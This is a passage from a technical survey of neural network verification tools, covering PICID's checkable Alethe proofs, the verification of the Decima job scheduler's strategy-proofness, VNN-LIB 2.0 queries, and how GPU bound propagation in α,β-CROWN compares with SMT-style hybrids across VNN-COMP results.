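PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a format designed for the SMT solver veriT and later adopted by cvc5. An Alethe proof is a list of numbered steps that starts from the constraints of the query. Each later step derives a new clause by a named rule, and the last one derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Carcara, an independent program written in Rust, checks every step.

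The query is written in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Each ReLU becomes a conditional constraint in which d = c if c ≥ 0, and d ≤ 0 otherwise.

Marabou's vectors need some conversion. A Farkas vector has one number per equation, while Alethe also requires a number for every bound. PICID takes these from the combined equation. For example, the coefficient of x2 above is −3, so the bound x2 ≥ 0 gets the number 3. With the names used here, the step for the first contradiction looks like this, where e1 to e5 are the equations:

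```
(step t1
  (cl (not e1) (not e2) (not e3) (not e4) (not e5)
      (not (>= x2 0)) (not (>= x3 0)) (not (>= g2 0))
      (not (<= x1 1)) (not (<= g1 0)) (not (<= y -2)))
  :rule la_generic
  :args (1 -1 -1 -1 1  3 1 1  1 1 1))
```

The clause says that the eleven constraints cannot all be true. The rule `la_generic` tells Carcara to multiply each constraint by its number and add up the results:

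(x1 − 3·x2 − x3 + g1 − g2 + y) + 3·x2 + x3 + g2 + (1 − x1) + (0 − g1) + (−2 − y) = −1

All the variables cancel, leaving −1. This is a contradiction, because the first bracket should be zero and the other terms cannot be negative. Isac and colleagues prove that this conversion works for every valid vector. PICID performs it with arbitrary-precision numbers, although the rest of Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic.

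Further steps turn this clause into the conflict clause. The equations and most of the bounds are part of the query, so Carcara can remove them from the clause. That leaves ¬(g1 ≤ 0), and since g1 ≤ 0 whenever neuron 1 is active, the result is ¬v1. From here on the proof is purely Boolean. CaDiCaL uses the LRAT format to record how it combines clauses, and this record translates directly into Alethe steps.

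CaDiCaL's steps also prove that the splits cover every case, which Marabou's own checker has to confirm separately. PICID writes a lemma's proof only after its analysis shows that the lemma is necessary. In the first example, Marabou could derive the lemma that neuron 2 is always active because 2·x2 + x3 is never negative. Neither contradiction uses that lemma, so PICID would not write it to the file.

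Marabou checks that each vector gives a negative number before writing it. If the check fails because of rounding errors, PICID writes a step with the rule `hole`, which marks a clause as unproved. Carcara then reports the proof as "holey" if all the other steps are correct. Such a proof is not strictly valid, but it identifies exactly which claims remain unproved. A user can pass those to a more precise solver, as with the leaves that Marabou's checker rejected.

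Like Marabou's native proofs, these do not cover preprocessing, which Isac and colleagues list as future work.

### Solving in parallel

PICID can also divide a query into subqueries and place them in a queue for several workers. Each worker has its own copy of CaDiCaL and writes its own part of the proof. If all subqueries are UNSAT, one worker adds the steps that join the parts into a single proof.

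The workers do not share the clauses they learn, so several may derive and prove the same lemma, which makes the proofs take longer to check. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tool solved, parallel solving reduced PICID's average time for UNSAT answers from 226 to 128 seconds but increased the average checking time from 114 to 288 seconds. Isac and colleagues plan to let workers share clauses together with their proofs.

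### Results on four benchmarks

The evaluation used aircraft networks (ACAS Xu), networks that certify the safety of control systems (CERSYVE), text classifiers (SAFENLP) and handwritten-digit classifiers (MNIST_FC). All tools ran on CPUs, and parallel PICID used 16 cores. The baseline was Marabou's proof-producing version, once with its native proofs and once with Alethe proofs.

| Benchmark (queries) | Answer | Marabou, native proofs | Marabou, Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID, parallel |
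|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | UNSAT | 87 | 82 | 95 | 110 |
| | SAT | 40 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| CERSYVE (20) | UNSAT | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| | SAT | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SAFENLP (1,080) | UNSAT | 209 | 202 | 246 | 263 |
| | SAT | 577 | 578 | 620 | 632 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | UNSAT | 165 | 165 | 209 | 215 |
| | SAT | 35 | 36 | 25 | 54 |

Without parallel solving, PICID gave 558 UNSAT answers, compared with 456 for Marabou, when both wrote Alethe proofs. On the UNSAT queries that every tool solved, PICID averaged 226 seconds on ACAS Xu, compared with 522 for Marabou, and 75 seconds on the digit classifiers, compared with 343.

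For SAT queries, PICID found 42 more counterexamples than Marabou with Alethe proofs on the text classifiers, but 11 fewer on the digit classifiers. One likely reason is that learned clauses only exclude cases, which can save wasted effort but does not guide the search towards a solution. Parallel solving more than made up for the loss on the digit classifiers.

Writing proofs in Alethe slows Marabou down. On the same ACAS Xu queries, its UNSAT answers took an average of 366 seconds with native proofs and 522 with Alethe proofs. PICID was faster than both versions, so clause learning saved more time here than the Alethe format added.

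Isac and colleagues report that PICID generated valid proofs in over 99% of cases. This figure must exclude answers without a proof. Of parallel PICID's 598 UNSAT answers, 527 (88%) came with a proof that Carcara found valid. Another 54 had no proof, and checking 12 others exceeded the time or memory limit. Every version that wrote Alethe proofs was missing the same number, so preprocessing probably settled those queries before proof production began.

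### When rounding errors give a wrong answer

On three of the benchmarks, Carcara accepted every proof it finished checking, except one ACAS Xu proof with a hole. CERSYVE's queries are numerically unstable, so only six of parallel PICID's ten UNSAT answers there had valid proofs. The other four show two ways a proof can expose a problem.

Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs as invalid. No other tool returned UNSAT on these queries, so nothing supports PICID's answers, though they may still be correct.

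The remaining two proofs had holes. In one case, PICID wrongly returned UNSAT for a query to which Marabou had found a counterexample. The holes marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. A user who required a complete proof would have treated the query as undecided instead of trusting PICID's answer that the network was safe.

Another tool has also given a wrong answer on this benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) marks its result as wrong on a CERSYVE query that has a counterexample. The organisers could detect the error because other tools had found that counterexample. A proof can reveal such a mistake even when no other tool has solved the query.

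### The comparison with NeuralSAT

Isac and colleagues also compared PICID with NeuralSAT, but technical limitations meant that they could generate NeuralSAT's proofs only for ACAS Xu. The table shows what happened to the proof of each UNSAT answer:

| Tool | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with a hole | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof | Average check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
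| Marabou, Alethe proofs | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 395 |
| PICID | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 503 |
| PICID, parallel | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1,014 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 22 | 55 | 2,816 |

NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries, including 45 with counterexamples. Even without a GPU, it averaged 49 seconds on the UNSAT queries that every tool solved, compared with 128 seconds for parallel PICID. Other verifiers are faster still. In VNN-COMP 2025, for example, seven tools proved one ACAS Xu requirement in 1.1 to 18.4 seconds each.

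Isac and colleagues acknowledge that PICID does not scale as well as the leading verifiers. They attribute this to its lack of symbolic bounding methods such as DeepPoly, which are hard to produce proofs for, and they plan to add such proofs.

The order changes if only answers with a valid proof count, with parallel PICID at 98 and NeuralSAT at 58. PICID's proofs also require fewer assumptions, because Carcara only has to confirm sums and Boolean steps, whereas NeuralSAT's checker relies on Gurobi being correct. Parallel solving contributed little to PICID's lead, since it added 15 UNSAT answers but only four valid proofs.

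However, ACAS Xu is a poor test of these proofs, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers, excludes it. The proof format cannot record splits on input ranges, which may explain some of the 55 missing proofs.

### How much clause learning contributed

The comparison with Marabou tests clause learning more directly than the experiments on Planet and NeuralSAT, because both versions use the same arithmetic solver. However, PICID also uses a different rule for choosing splits and deletes unnecessary lemmas to save memory, and both changes could have contributed to the results. When Isac and colleagues tested proof minimisation, deleting lemmas alone produced 107 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, compared with 95 for PICID without parallel solving, although the two sets of experiments may have used different machines and limits.

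The baseline is also weaker than Marabou at its best because it runs without DeepPoly. The results therefore show that clause learning helps a verifier with fairly weak bounds. A verifier with stronger bounds would close many cases before reaching a conflict to learn from, so the gain might be smaller.

Clause learning should help most when the specification restricts the phases. In the 2025 version of the paper, Isac and colleagues tested queries with neural activation patterns, which require certain neurons to be active or inactive. Their tool outperformed even optimised verifiers on these queries. Across that version's benchmarks, it was two to three times as fast as a similar approach.

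The digit classifiers would allow a fairer comparison with NeuralSAT. Some of NeuralSAT's test networks come from the same benchmark, but nobody has yet run both tools on the same selection. On these classifiers, Carcara accepted 207 of parallel PICID's 215 UNSAT answers, taking 263 seconds per check on average.

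## Verifying the Decima job scheduler: what a constraint-based query can express

Most of the queries so far concern one network, give each input its own range and set a linear condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical query as a condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, both usually linear. A solver that accepts arbitrary constraints should be most useful for queries that do not fit this form. One such query concerns Decima, a neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next.

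### Decima and strategy-proofness

Users of a shared cluster submit jobs made up of several stages, some of which need the results of others. Decima represents each job as a graph with one node per stage. It scores every stage that is ready to run, and the cluster runs the highest-scoring one. Learned schedulers like Decima finish jobs faster than hand-written rules, but nobody knew whether users could cheat them. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) checks whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get their jobs to run earlier by misreporting what they need. Unlike a first-in-first-out queue, a trained network is not guaranteed to have this property.

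The check starts from a particular set of jobs in which Decima picks a stage from an honest user's job. A dishonest user then changes two numbers for each ready stage of another job, the total duration D and the number of tasks N. The new values D′ and N′ must satisfy:

D ≤ D′ ≤ 20·D,  N ≤ N′ ≤ 20·N,  D′/N′ ≥ D/N

The property holds if Decima still picks no stage of the dishonest user's job. It covers users who exaggerate but not those who understate, and each query covers only one starting set of jobs.

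Several things set this query apart from the typical form:

- *The network depends on the jobs.* Decima is a graph neural network (GNN), which applies the same small networks at every node and passes the results along the edges. Each set of jobs therefore produces a different overall network, which is hard to represent in ONNX, the usual file format.
- *The inputs depend on each other.* The condition on D′/N′ relates two inputs, so the permitted inputs do not form a box. Since D and N are known numbers, it is still a linear constraint, N·D′ ≥ D·N′.
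- *A violation is an "or".* The dishonest user succeeds if any one of the job's ready stages gets the highest score.
- *Decisions follow one another.* A false report might pay off only several decisions later, so a full check has to include several runs of the scheduler.

For a single decision, though, the result is still one large network with linear constraints, so a bounding method could in principle handle it once someone had built the network and the query.

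### Writing the scheduler as constraints

Each node i has input features xᵢ, such as its duration and number of tasks. Decima calculates a summary of the node, eᵢ, from these features and the summaries of its neighbours:

eᵢ = g(Σ f(eⱼ)) + xᵢ

The sum is over the neighbours j, and f and g are small networks. Another small network turns eᵢ and information about all the jobs into a score pᵢ.

Marabou's Python interface lets users enter such calculations directly as variables and constraints. Suppose node 2 has a single neighbour, node 3, f leaves its input unchanged, and g consists of one neuron with weight 0.5. The formula then becomes three constraints:

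1. t = 0.5·e3
2. r = LeakyReLU(t)
3. e2 = r + x2

Decima uses the leaky ReLU, max(αx, x), which multiplies negative inputs by a small number α instead of replacing them with zero. Like the ReLU, it has two linear phases.

If the dishonest user's ready stages are nodes 1 and 2, and the other jobs' ready stages are nodes 5 and 6, a violation is:

(p1 > p5 and p1 > p6) or (p2 > p5 and p2 > p6)

### Recovering the layers

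DeepPoly requires the order in which the network calculates its values, but a list of constraints does not include it. A program can recover the order by starting from the inputs and looking for constraints with only one unknown variable. In the example, once e3 is known, the first constraint determines t, the second determines r and the third determines e2. Variables that the program can determine together form a layer.

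The layer containing e2 depends on both r and the original input x2. The link from x2 skips the layers in between, which makes it a residual connection. Wu and colleagues report in their 2024 description of Marabou 2.0 that the tool used Decima's constraints to infer a feed-forward network with residual connections, then used that network to compute bounds. Marabou stores the layers as a graph, so they do not have to form a chain.

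This approach can fail even on simple constraints. For example, the equations u + v = 1 and u − v = x1, where x1 is an input, determine u and v for every value of x1. But each equation contains two unknowns, so the approach cannot choose either variable next. If Marabou cannot infer a network, it can still search, but without network-wide bounds. On the small network from earlier sections, this would raise the initial upper bound on s from 3 to 4. In a deep network, the bounds would probably loosen far more. Marabou therefore accepts more queries than it can solve efficiently.

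### Tightening bounds from both ends

Decima's unrolled network has 140 layers, counting linear and activation layers separately. Wu and colleagues note that existing verifiers typically target networks with fewer than 20 layers, and that errors in forward bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Their forward-backward analysis reduces these errors by also working back from the output condition:

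1. *Forward.* Run DeepPoly from the inputs to the outputs. If the output bounds rule out a violation, the property holds.
2. *Backward.* Assume that a violation occurs. Starting at the output, solve two linear programs per neuron to find the lowest and highest values consistent with the violation.
3. *Compare.* If the ranges from the two directions do not overlap for some neuron, the violation is impossible. Otherwise, repeat the forward pass with the narrower ranges.

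Suppose the small network has one more neuron, y = ReLU(s − 1.5), and the query is whether y can be at least 1. The forward pass gives y ≤ 1.5, which leaves the query open. In the backward pass, y ≥ 1 requires s ≥ 2.5, which forces a and b to be active, as in earlier sections. The next forward pass can then use s = 2x1 ≤ 2, which gives y ≤ 0.5, so y cannot reach 1 and no split is needed.

Planet also used the specification to tighten early layers, but each of its linear programs covered the whole network. Here, each neuron's linear program includes only its own layer and the ones after it, and neurons in the same layer can be processed in parallel. If a layer feeds several later layers, the analysis has to finish all of them before processing that layer. The analysis stops when a round fixes no more phases, usually within six rounds.

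The output condition contains an "or" over the dishonest user's stages. Checking each stage separately takes a long time if there are many, so Wu and colleagues check several at once. Because the same network h scores every stage, they can replace several summaries with one variable whose range covers them all. In their example, three summaries lie in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5], so the new variable ranges over [−2, 5]. If no value in that range can produce a winning score, none of the three stages can win. If the check fails, they remove the summary that widens the range most, here the third, and check it separately. The range for the other two then shrinks to [−2, 3].

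### Results on Decima

Wu and colleagues tested 298 single-decision queries with 5 or 10 jobs each. The networks had a median of 5,845 leaky ReLUs for 5 jobs and 10,997 for 10. They chose situations in which the dishonest user's job already had a score close to the winner's, so that a false report was more likely to succeed. If the bounds did not settle a query, Gurobi searched a mixed-integer encoding. These are the numbers of queries solved within an hour on 32 threads:

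| Bounds computed before Gurobi's search | 5 jobs, of 66 | 10 jobs, of 232 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, forward only | 26 | 207 |
| One backward pass added | 46 | 224 |
| Repeated forward and backward passes | 49 | 226 |

The first version is equivalent to the verifier ERAN in its best configuration. Repeating the passes solved five more queries than a single backward pass did, but raised the average time for the 10-job queries from 206 to 324 seconds. Checking several stages at once roughly halved the total time on 10-job queries with at least four stages to check.

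Decima was strategy-proof in most cases. The paper reports 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries. These add up to 305 rather than 298, so at least one figure is wrong.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off Gurobi's search and allowed users to exaggerate by a factor of at most 8. DeepPoly alone proved none of the 298 properties, while repeated forward and backward passes proved 119. On two ordinary digit classifiers, the repeated passes raised the number of images proved robust from 55 to 102 out of 200.

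For sequences of five decisions, the query has to describe how each decision changes the jobs. Encoding the whole scheduler again at every step timed out after two hours on 15 of 55 starting situations. Removing a stage affects only the job it belongs to, so a better encoding reuses the calculations for all the other jobs. It finished every case, in 1,129 seconds on average.

Ignoring the earlier decisions was faster still, at 350 seconds, but the search explored impossible sequences in 30 of the 55 cases. In one case, it visited 203 sequences when only two were possible. On those 30 cases, the precise encoding proved 22 properties and found 8 counterexamples. The encoding that ignored earlier decisions proved 19 and could not produce counterexamples.

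In 2024, Wu and colleagues presented the Decima result as an application of Marabou, but the tool in the 2022 paper is called vegas, and Gurobi searched over the cases in its experiments. The results support writing such a query as constraints and tightening bounds from both ends, but they are not a test of Marabou's own search.

### Smooth functions and the limits of PICID

Some constraints that a solver accepts can still be difficult for it to solve, such as smooth functions like the sigmoid, which have no phases to split on. Marabou handles the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent by incremental linearisation, which refines a linear approximation step by step. The approximation contains the true curve, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the real function. If the solver finds a solution that is not on the curve, it adds constraints to exclude that solution and tries again.

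For example, the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.881. If a solution has x = 2 and y = 0.95, the tangent at that point excludes it:

y ≤ 0.881 + 0.105·(x − 2)

This is valid for all x ≥ 0, where the curve bends downwards. If y is too low instead, the solver can use two straight lines below the curve that meet it at x = 2, one for each side of that point. That adds a case split, which an SMT-style search can handle. But no finite number of lines matches the curve exactly, so when a property only just holds, the process may take a very long time or never finish.

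Bounding tools cover more functions here. α,β-CROWN also supports trigonometric functions, for example, and includes general nonlinear functions in its branch-and-bound search.

PICID accepts only ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues expect that adding other piecewise-linear functions would be straightforward, though their proofs would need new rules. A user could already rewrite Decima's activation function for PICID:

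LeakyReLU(x) = α·x + (1 − α)·ReLU(x)

The "or" in the output condition could be split into one query per stage, but the lack of strong bounds is a greater obstacle. DeepPoly alone proved none of the Decima properties, and PICID lacks even DeepPoly, so it probably cannot verify a network with 140 layers.

### What other verifiers can now accept

VNN-LIB, the competition's query format, used to restrict what a query could express. Version 1.0 assumed one network with a single input and output, and Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out that it could not refer to several networks or to hidden neurons. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one file. The solver could then no longer share bounds between identical copies, and the merged file was not the one people would deploy.

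Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a version that removes these restrictions. Suppose someone wants to prove that increasing x1 never lowers the output of the small network. A violation needs two inputs, so the query declares two copies. Without the input ranges, it looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
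  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> S[0] T[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same network file. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values in hidden layers. The type `real` lets the solver ignore rounding in the deployed network.

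The grammar also allows products of variables, so conditions can be nonlinear. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists nonlinear conditions among the improvements, although Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic operations as unchanged from version 1.0.

The new format could also describe several of Decima's decisions, with one network per step and constraints linking their inputs. However, its declarations relate only whole networks, so they could not specify that two different networks share most of their calculations. The five-step encoding was fast because of this sharing.

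### Relational queries without an SMT core

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, handles such relations with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each variable as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Suppose x lies in [0, 2], and u is larger than x by an amount between 0 and 1. With the unknowns k and m, the zonotope is:

x = 1 + k
u = 1.5 + k + 0.5·m

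Since k cancels, u − x = 0.5 + 0.5·m, which is never negative. Separate ranges for x and u would allow any difference from −2 to 3. Each unstable ReLU adds a new unknown for the approximation error, so the values lose some of this relation as they pass through the network. PyRAT's developers say that relational zonotopes let it handle the new queries.

The 2026 competition tested them in its extended track, which consists of benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main ranking. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600.0, ahead of Vibecheck (574.0) and PyRAT (478.0). Vibecheck is a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool. Four of the six benchmarks were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and had 50 queries each. The table gives the number of proofs, followed by the number of counterexamples:

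| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – |
| Smart Turn (multimodal) | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – |

Only the first and third benchmarks show that the tools can prove such properties, because every query in the other two had a counterexample. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of the four benchmarks, but the first presumably compares pairs of networks with the same structure. Reluplex could settle queries about two copies of a network only when the network was small, but those queries covered the whole input space and may have been much harder.

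On the cruise control queries, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 and found 16 counterexamples, while two other tools found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have answered UNSAT on at least one query where another tool found a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points but does not count as evidence against an UNSAT answer. A checkable proof would help to settle such a case.

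The extended track results do not show how the hybrids would have done, because NeuralSAT entered only the regular track and Marabou and PICID did not compete.

### Which queries still need a logical solver

Bounding tools can handle queries with several networks, related inputs, or an "or" condition if they can turn the query into a single calculation from inputs to outputs, so these features alone don't require an SMT-style solver. Even a query built from pure logic may not require one. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both solved every instance in a regular-track benchmark that encodes 100 random Boolean formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks.

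Constraints that do not describe such a calculation are harder to express without a logical solver. The pair u + v = 1 and u − v = x1 is a simple example. Marabou directly accepts variables such as u and v that belong to no network, but VNN-LIB 2.0 has no way to declare them. A user can often solve such equations by hand first. If the user doesn't, Marabou may lose its own network-wide bounds.

A logical solver would have a clearer advantage if a query combined a network with other kinds of reasoning, for example about a program that uses integers and lists to decide when to use a controller's output. General SMT solvers already combine theories in this way, but they are far too slow on the networks themselves. PICID's design allows more theory solvers, but so far it has only one, for linear real arithmetic.

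## Speed compared: the hybrids against GPU bound propagation

α,β-CROWN, the GPU branch-and-bound verifier, has won the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, every time from 2023 to 2026. The table compares it with the hybrids.

| Verifier | Work at each state | Hardware | States at once | Learned from a failed branch | Proof of UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | interval pass, linear program | CPU | one | shortened clause | none |
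| Reluplex | simplex pivots, bounds from tableau rows | CPU | one | which split to undo | none |
| Marabou 2.0 | DeepPoly, linear program, DeepSoI | CPU | one per worker | nothing by default | Farkas vectors, with DeepPoly off |
| PICID | simplex pivots, bounds from tableau rows | CPU | one per worker | clause from a Farkas vector | Alethe proof of phases and arithmetic |
| NeuralSAT | CROWN-style bounds, extra tightening of some neurons | GPU, plus Gurobi | up to 4,000 in tests | clause, with no published way to shorten it | list of cases for Gurobi to solve again |
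| α,β-CROWN | CROWN-style bounds with tuned slopes | GPU | a batch | shortened inequality | none of its own |

### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

A GPU is fast when it applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Back-substitution works this way, because the network's weights are the same in every state and only the lines that replace the ReLUs differ. On the small network with s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), DeepPoly first bounds s by a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. It then multiplies these coefficients by the weights that define a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. With one row per state, a single matrix product does this for all of them:

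| Phases fixed | Coefficients of a, b | Coefficients of x1, x2 | Constant | Upper limit of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a inactive | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a active | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| a active, b inactive | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| both active | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The whole batch needs one matrix product per layer, so a thousand more states would add a thousand rows to the matrix without adding any steps.

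The α and β in α,β-CROWN's name are numbers that it tunes to tighten these bounds. α is the slope of the lower line for an unstable ReLU. DeepPoly uses either α = 0 or α = 1, which give d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c, but d ≥ α·c is valid for any α between 0 and 1. For the output p − q, DeepPoly chose α = 1, and full back-substitution gave an upper limit of 3. Any α from 0 to 0.5 gives the true maximum, 2.

β is a weight on the constraint that a split adds. Take the conflict from the first DPLL(T) example, where x2 ≥ −0.5, a is inactive, b is active and the query is s ≥ 1.25. Here s = b = x1 − x2, so substituting the input ranges gives an upper limit of 1.5. But a ≤ 0, so for any β ≥ 0:

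s ≤ b − β·a = (1 − β)·x1 − (1 + β)·x2

With β = 1 the right side is −2·x2, which is at most 1, and the state is UNSAT. β plays the same role here as an entry in a Farkas vector. Simplex finds such numbers exactly, while α,β-CROWN approaches them by gradient ascent. Zhou and colleagues prove that the bound is valid for any permitted values of these parameters. The verifier can therefore stop after a few steps, and it can run those steps on every state in a batch at once.

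Simplex is much harder to batch than bound propagation. Each pivot rewrites the tableau and depends on the assignment the previous pivot produced. Two search states usually need different pivots, and different numbers of them, so a GPU would have to run thousands of unrelated sequences, each with its own tableau. Marabou also saves time by continuing from its current tableau after it backtracks, which only works if it processes states one after another.

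A single clause database causes a similar problem. One clause forces a phase, which may cause another clause to force the next, so the clauses the solver will read are unpredictable. If thousands of states shared a database, each new clause would also have to reach all of them. VeriStable therefore shares clauses only between rounds, so a state cannot use clauses learned from other states in the same round. These arguments are based on how the algorithms work, not on measurements of simplex or clause learning on GPUs.

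### Time per state

Marabou's DeepSoI search took about 14 milliseconds per state with three rejected switches allowed, compared with Planet's 1.5 milliseconds on ACAS Xu. These figures give a rough comparison of throughput.

Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 142 million subproblems and 115 seconds for α,β-CROWN on 40 verified properties of neural network controllers. It is unclear whether the time is a total or an average per query. Assuming the subproblem count is a total, each subproblem took about 0.8 microseconds if the time is also a total, or 32 microseconds if it is an average. Even 32 microseconds is over 400 times as fast as Marabou's figure, but the networks and hardware were different, so the ratio does not compare the algorithms directly.

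The same page shows that a tighter method can take much longer per subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) presents an addition to α,β-CROWN that uses linear constraints, mostly by-products of bound propagation, to cut away parts of the input region and tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. NeuralSAT narrows its input ranges for a similar purpose but uses a linear programming solver, whereas this method runs on the GPU. For the method's most thorough setting, Wizwand lists 5.3 million subproblems and 84 seconds on the same 40 properties. The number of subproblems fell by 96% but the time by only 27%, so each subproblem took about 20 times as long. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN's developers reported a larger saving on problems of this kind, over 50% of the running time.

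### Clause learning without a clause database

In α,β-CROWN's ordinary search, branches share no information, so the order in which the verifier explores them does not affect the total time. BICCOS, the method by which Zhou and colleagues turn failed branches into inequalities, changes this. With z = 1 for an active neuron and z = 0 for an inactive one, each inequality has the form:

(sum of z over the neurons fixed as active) − (sum of z over those fixed as inactive) ≤ (number fixed as active) − 1

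Each state has a different set of fixed neurons, so some of the z's in an inequality are already constants. Rewriting every inequality for every state would take too long on a GPU. Zhou and colleagues instead changed the bound formula to account for the fixed neurons, so all states use the same inequalities. This turns the clause database into a matrix of coefficients that a whole batch can use at once.

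Other parts of BICCOS also have counterparts in SMT solvers:

- *Shortening.* BICCOS never drops a split whose multiplier in the bound is above zero. PICID also gets its clauses from multipliers, but it doesn't have to recompute a bound to check them.
- *Merging.* From z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0, BICCOS concludes that z1 = 0. This is the resolution rule that NeuralSAT applies to clauses.
- *Search order.* BICCOS explores the tree level by level, because a failure near the root involves few splits and gives a short inequality.

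An earlier version of α,β-CROWN took its inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, which may not find any within the time limit if the network is large. The solver's inequalities brought no gain on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two benchmarks of large image classifiers. BICCOS's inequalities improved results on both, and also cut the average time on TinyImageNet from 29 to 14 seconds. On an older benchmark, oval22, the solver's inequalities raised the number verified from 20 to 25, and BICCOS raised it to 26.

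### The competition record

In the competition, each team picks one of several equally priced cloud machines. One has 64 virtual CPU cores, and another has 32 cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and a negative total counts as zero.

The scores below are for the main ranking, which since 2024 has covered only the regular track. They come from *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), the 2025 report and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

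| Year | Benchmarks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 930.9 (1st) | 547.0 (4th) | 594.1 (2nd) |
| 2024, official | 12 | 1200.0 (1st) | 0 (8th) | 751.0 (3rd) |
| 2024, corrected | 12 | 1200.0 (1st) | 1113.1 (2nd) | 751.0 (4th) |
| 2025 | 16 | 1566.9 (1st) | 1430.2 (2nd) | did not enter |
| 2026 | 24 | 2344.0 (1st) | 1725.5 (4th) | did not enter |

Marabou was the best CPU tool in 2023, less than nine points ahead of PyRAT. In 2024 PyRAT overtook it, also on CPUs. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou proved 134 ACAS Xu requirements, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and matched α,β-CROWN on two other benchmarks. It fell behind on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where it found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved no requirements, while α,β-CROWN proved 117 and 131. The lack of a GPU cannot fully explain this, because PyRAT proved 67 and 48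 on the same type of machine.

NeuralSAT's official score in 2024 was zero because it reported its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the organisers expected, and their scripts counted 281 of them as wrong answers. NeuralSAT placed second in the corrected ranking.

### NeuralSAT's drop in 2026

NeuralSAT scored 91% as many points as α,β-CROWN in 2025 but 74% in 2026. Both reports list the same commit (code version identifier) for NeuralSAT, which suggests that its rivals improved while it did not change. This evidence is weak because CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 also list the same commit, even though they link to different repositories.

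Of the 618.5 points between NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN in 2026, 383 came from four benchmarks on which NeuralSAT scored zero. It solved nothing on two of them, one on the stability of controllers and one on traffic signs. On the other two, penalties for wrong answers cancelled out the points for its correct ones. Without those penalties it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT, which scored 1,813.6. Vibecheck, the other tool that overtook it, was new.

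The number of UNSAT answers is a better measure of a verifier's search than the total score, because attack programs find most counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without any case splits. On a CPU machine, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but gave only 544 UNSAT answers, compared with 1,982. NeuralSAT gave 1,639, more than PyRAT's 1,586. These are the UNSAT answers on some of the benchmarks:

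| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 54 |
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 121 | 120 | 118 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 88 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 139 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | 27 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Database and networking components | 194 | 184 | 121 | 163 | 26 |
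| Stability of controllers | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

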